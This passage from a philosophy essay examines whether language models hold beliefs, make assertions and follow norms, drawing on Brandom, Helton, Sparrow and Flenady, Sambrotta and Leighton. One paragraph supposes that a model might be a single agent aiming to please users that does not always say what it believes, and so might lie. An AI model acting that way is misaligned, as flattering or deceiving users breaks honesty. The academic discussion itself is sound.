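Experiments that test whether a model's internal states track truth have a similar limit. Some researchers have claimed to find states that distinguish true statements from false ones, though Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have argued that these studies are flawed. Even a perfect probe would show only that a state correlates with truth, as the needle of a fuel gauge correlates with the level of petrol. It wouldn't show that the state is defective when it fails to match the truth.

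### Whether a model can change its mind

The philosopher Grace Helton argued in 2018 that people have a belief only if they are obliged to change it when they get strong evidence against it. They can be obliged to do this only if they are able to, so a mental state they can't change in response to evidence isn't a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether this rules out beliefs in language models, whose weights stay fixed after training.

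They answer that a model can respond to evidence within a conversation. When the woman in the earlier example tells the chatbot that she is in London, it stops recommending bistros in Paris, although its weights haven't changed. They suggest that a model might therefore have *occurrent* beliefs, which consist in its activity during a conversation, even if the information stored in its weights doesn't amount to belief. Models would then be very unlike people, who go on believing that Paris is in France while they are asleep, because a model would believe it only while the subject was under discussion.

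Hofweber and colleagues are more doubtful, because they don't think we yet know what would count as evidence for a language model. In their view, when developers correct a false belief by editing a model's weights, the change comes from outside and the model isn't responding to a reason. This is true of editing, but the woman's message looks much more like evidence. Helton's argument also makes the ability to change a belief only *necessary* for being under the obligation. If the chatbot has the ability, one objection to its having beliefs fails, but we still have no reason to think it is obliged to do anything.

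Camila Hernandez Flowerman goes further and argues that no language model, given its structure, could have beliefs if belief is subject to a norm. She distinguishes three kinds of view, which roughly correspond to the no-norm, conceptual and authority views. She argues that models cannot have beliefs or intentions if either the conceptual or the authority view is right.

This is easier to accept on the authority view, since it is hard to see how a system that couldn't grasp a reason could be under a real obligation. On the conceptual view, however, people can judge a state by the standard of truth even if the system knows nothing about that standard, so some other requirement would have to rule out beliefs in models. Perhaps belief has to respond to evidence in a way that their structure doesn't allow. People who deny that belief has any norm can also accept this requirement, because it is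 about causes and effects. If models fail it, they have no beliefs on any of the three views, and the norm adds nothing to the argument.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether they have beliefs, because belief also requires stable dispositions to act. Programs built on language models can now break a programming task into parts, write the code, test it and try again when it fails. It is natural to describe this in terms of beliefs and plans. But users set the goals, and rewording a request slightly can change what the model does. Goldstein and Levinstein consider two explanations of this instability. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with beliefs of its own, or there might be one agent with a constant aim, such as pleasing the user, that doesn't always say what it believes.

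We have to choose between these explanations before we can count a model's contradictions against it, because they differ on how many agents there are. Suppose a chatbot tells one user that a bridge is safe and another that it isn't. If each conversation is a separate agent, no norm of consistency has been broken, just as none is broken when two people disagree. If there is only one agent, it has either contradicted itself or lied.

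### Who answers for what a chatbot says

Suppose the woman had taken the chatbot's advice and booked a table near the Bastille for tonight. She would have reason to complain, but it isn't obvious to whom. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that nobody has told her anything unless a person takes responsibility for the chatbot's output.

Sparrow and Flenady rely on Brandom's view that to assert something is to become responsible for defending it. Most people who write about the ethics of AI agree that we can't hold machines responsible for what they do. If both views are right, machines can't assert anything, and a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe anything unless a person vouches for it. Sparrow and Flenady call this the testimony gap.

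They explain it with one of Brandom's examples, a parrot that squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener can conclude that something red is nearby by relying on their own belief that the parrot is reliable, but the parrot hasn't *claimed* that anything is red. Similarly, a doctor who accepts a program's diagnosis has to answer for it herself. If the diagnosis is wrong, "the machine said so" may excuse her, but it doesn't justify what she told the patient.

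Sparrow and Flenady argue that we can hold somebody responsible only if we can make sense of their feeling remorse, and that we distinguish remorse from mere annoyance by people's faces and voices. We would have no idea how to tell the two apart in something that looks like a filing cabinet, so they conclude that we can't hold machines responsible. They admit that this explanation is controversial, but say that their argument works as long as machines aren't moral agents, whatever the reason.

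But assertion doesn't seem to require moral responsibility. A three-year-old who says that the ball is under the bed isn't a full moral agent, and we wouldn't blame her much if she was wrong. Still, we can ask whether she saw it there, and she can take back what she said. She is answerable in a modest way, and it would be strange to deny that she made a claim. Sparrow and Flenady need to show that a chatbot can't be answerable even to this extent.

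Sparrow and Flenady also argue that words must connect with action. Brandom describes a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but has no idea that this is a reason to leave, and so doesn't really mean it. They say ChatGPT can report that whatever is red is coloured but can't stop at a red light. This is a fair objection to a program that only produces text. It applies less clearly to the systems Goldstein and Levinstein mention, in which a language model controls a robotic arm that can pick out a bag of crisps on request.

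The testimony gap also concerns assertion, not belief. Malcolm's dog believes something without asserting anything, and Lance's "Clinton" asserts many things he doesn't believe. A machine's inability to assert anything shows that it has no beliefs only if, as Brandom holds, a belief is a commitment that one could express by asserting it.

### Following a pattern and following a rule

*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* draws a stronger conclusion from Brandom's views, and Sambrotta (2026) presents and defends its argument in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*. The argument is that following a rule takes more than producing behaviour that fits it, which is all language models do. They have learned which words tend to follow which, whereas somebody who understands a claim knows what it implies and what it excludes. On this view, better training won't help, because statistical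 regularities, however sophisticated, can't amount to norms of inference.

Sambrotta answers the objection that developers correct models too by arguing that correcting a child is different. A child's parents treat her as having committed herself to something, which she must defend or take back, while developers' ratings only make some of a model's answers more likely than others.

This difference is real, but at first it lies in the parents' attitude, not in the child. A very young child doesn't understand that she has committed herself to anything, and on Sellars's account her parents' praise simply makes some of her responses more likely. Raters who mark an answer as false are also treating it as incorrect, much as Brandom's villagers do with their sticks. Sellars would say that children eventually become trainers themselves, but developers already use models to rate other models' answers.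 Sambrotta could say that such a model only imitates criticism, but to show this he would have to rely again on premise (3), the claim that statistical regularities never amount to norms.

The Othello model was trained only to predict the next move, but to do this it learned to keep track of the board. So it may also be misleading to say that language models learn only which words follow which.

Sambrotta also discusses what to call a chatbot's output if it isn't an assertion. It could be an assertion by proxy, like a press officer's statement, but usually nobody has authorised the chatbot to speak for them. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne have compared it to the first assertions of small children, but Sambrotta rejects the comparison because he thinks models have no grasp of norms of inference at all. Fintan Mallory suggests that users engage in a kind of make-believe, treating the text as if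 someone had asserted it. Sambrotta favours this view and calls the results "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but commit nobody to anything. Similarly, an actor who says "I do" in a stage wedding isn't married afterwards. But the audience knows it is watching a play, whereas many people who ask a chatbot for directions aren't pretending.

### Sensitive to norms without being responsible

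In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton defends a position between these. He grants that models have no beliefs, intentions or awareness, but thinks they still take part in language. In one example, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model mentions the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. When the user explains that she meant Paris, Texas, the model apologises and describes the town's replica of the tower. The exchange clears up a misunderstanding, which is a large part of what we use language for.

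Leighton calls a language model *norm-sensitive* because it adjusts its output to norms of grammar, relevance and correction. It isn't *norm-responsible*, which would require it to recognise its claims as its own commitments, admit its mistakes as mistakes, understand what its reasons are for, and bear the consequences when it gets things wrong. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering doesn't meet these conditions, since it may reach the opposite conclusion in a new conversation without any pressure to reconcile the two. A model that stores notes from earlier conversations doesn't meet them either, because it can retrieve what it said without treating it as binding.

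The distinction between norm-sensitivity and norm-responsibility is useful, but it doesn't settle whether models have beliefs. Malcolm's dog is at most norm-sensitive, since it never thinks of its own beliefs as mistaken. If belief requires norm-responsibility, dogs and one-year-olds have no beliefs either. If norm-sensitivity is enough, Leighton can't deny that models have beliefs merely because they aren't responsible for what they say. Norm-sensitivity is also hard to distinguish from a complicated disposition. Leighton explains it by what raters rewarded, so a dispositionalist can accept everything he says about it.

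Leighton is also replying to philosophers who think that the text models produce has no meaning, including Hattiangadi, who argued for this with Anders Schoubye in 2025. They object that models lack the intentions that give words meaning. One can hold this whether or not there are norms for meaning, so it is consistent with Hattiangadi's rejection of the idea that meaning implies any "ought". Paul Grice had proposed that speakers mean something by their words only if they intend to produce a response in their hearers and intend the hearers to recognise that intention. Leighton answers that a map can be right or wrong without intending anything, and that a passer-by can learn about the weather from a note saying "It's raining" that somebody scribbled absent-mindedly. The map is a good example of content without intentions of its own, though Hattiangadi could reply that somebody intended it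 to show where the streets are.

Whether a language model's text has meaning is a separate question from whether the model has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine somebody who reads French sentences aloud without knowing any French. We may wonder whether the words mean anything when that person says them, but we don't doubt that the person has beliefs.

### Practice and feedback

Ryle thought that intelligent capacities differ from habits because people who exercise them are still learning. Kasirzadeh and McGeer apply his ideas to machines in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*. They contrast the dispositions of objects, such as fragility, with the abilities of agents, which include both habits and skills. A vase doesn't have to do anything to become fragile, but a dog learns to sit on command, and a person learns French, by practising and adjusting to the results. These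 abilities also fade without practice, while a vase stays fragile even if nobody drops it.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer argue that, by this test, programs that apply fixed rules of logic have only the dispositions of objects. Programs that learn by reinforcement, trying things out and adjusting to rewards, can have abilities like those of agents. They don't think these abilities fit neatly into the human division between habits and skills, so they propose a third, "blended" kind.

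The second stage in training a chatbot often uses reinforcement learning, so we might expect the same to be true of language models, but there are two difficulties. First, Kasirzadeh and McGeer use "practice" to mean *intentionally* trying to do something, and practice in this sense can't explain how a system comes to have intentions. Second, a chatbot's weights normally stay the same after training, so its abilities don't decline if nobody uses it for a year or improve when it talks to people. In this respect a trained chatbot is more like the vase than the dog.

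Leighton makes a similar point about correction. If a user tells a chatbot that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, it will agree, but in a new conversation it may say "Sydney" again. He concludes that it never really revised anything. This shows that the chatbot doesn't learn from its mistakes as Ryle's mountaineer does, but it may still have made one. A man with severe amnesia may also say "Sydney" again the day after being corrected, and he is wrong both times.
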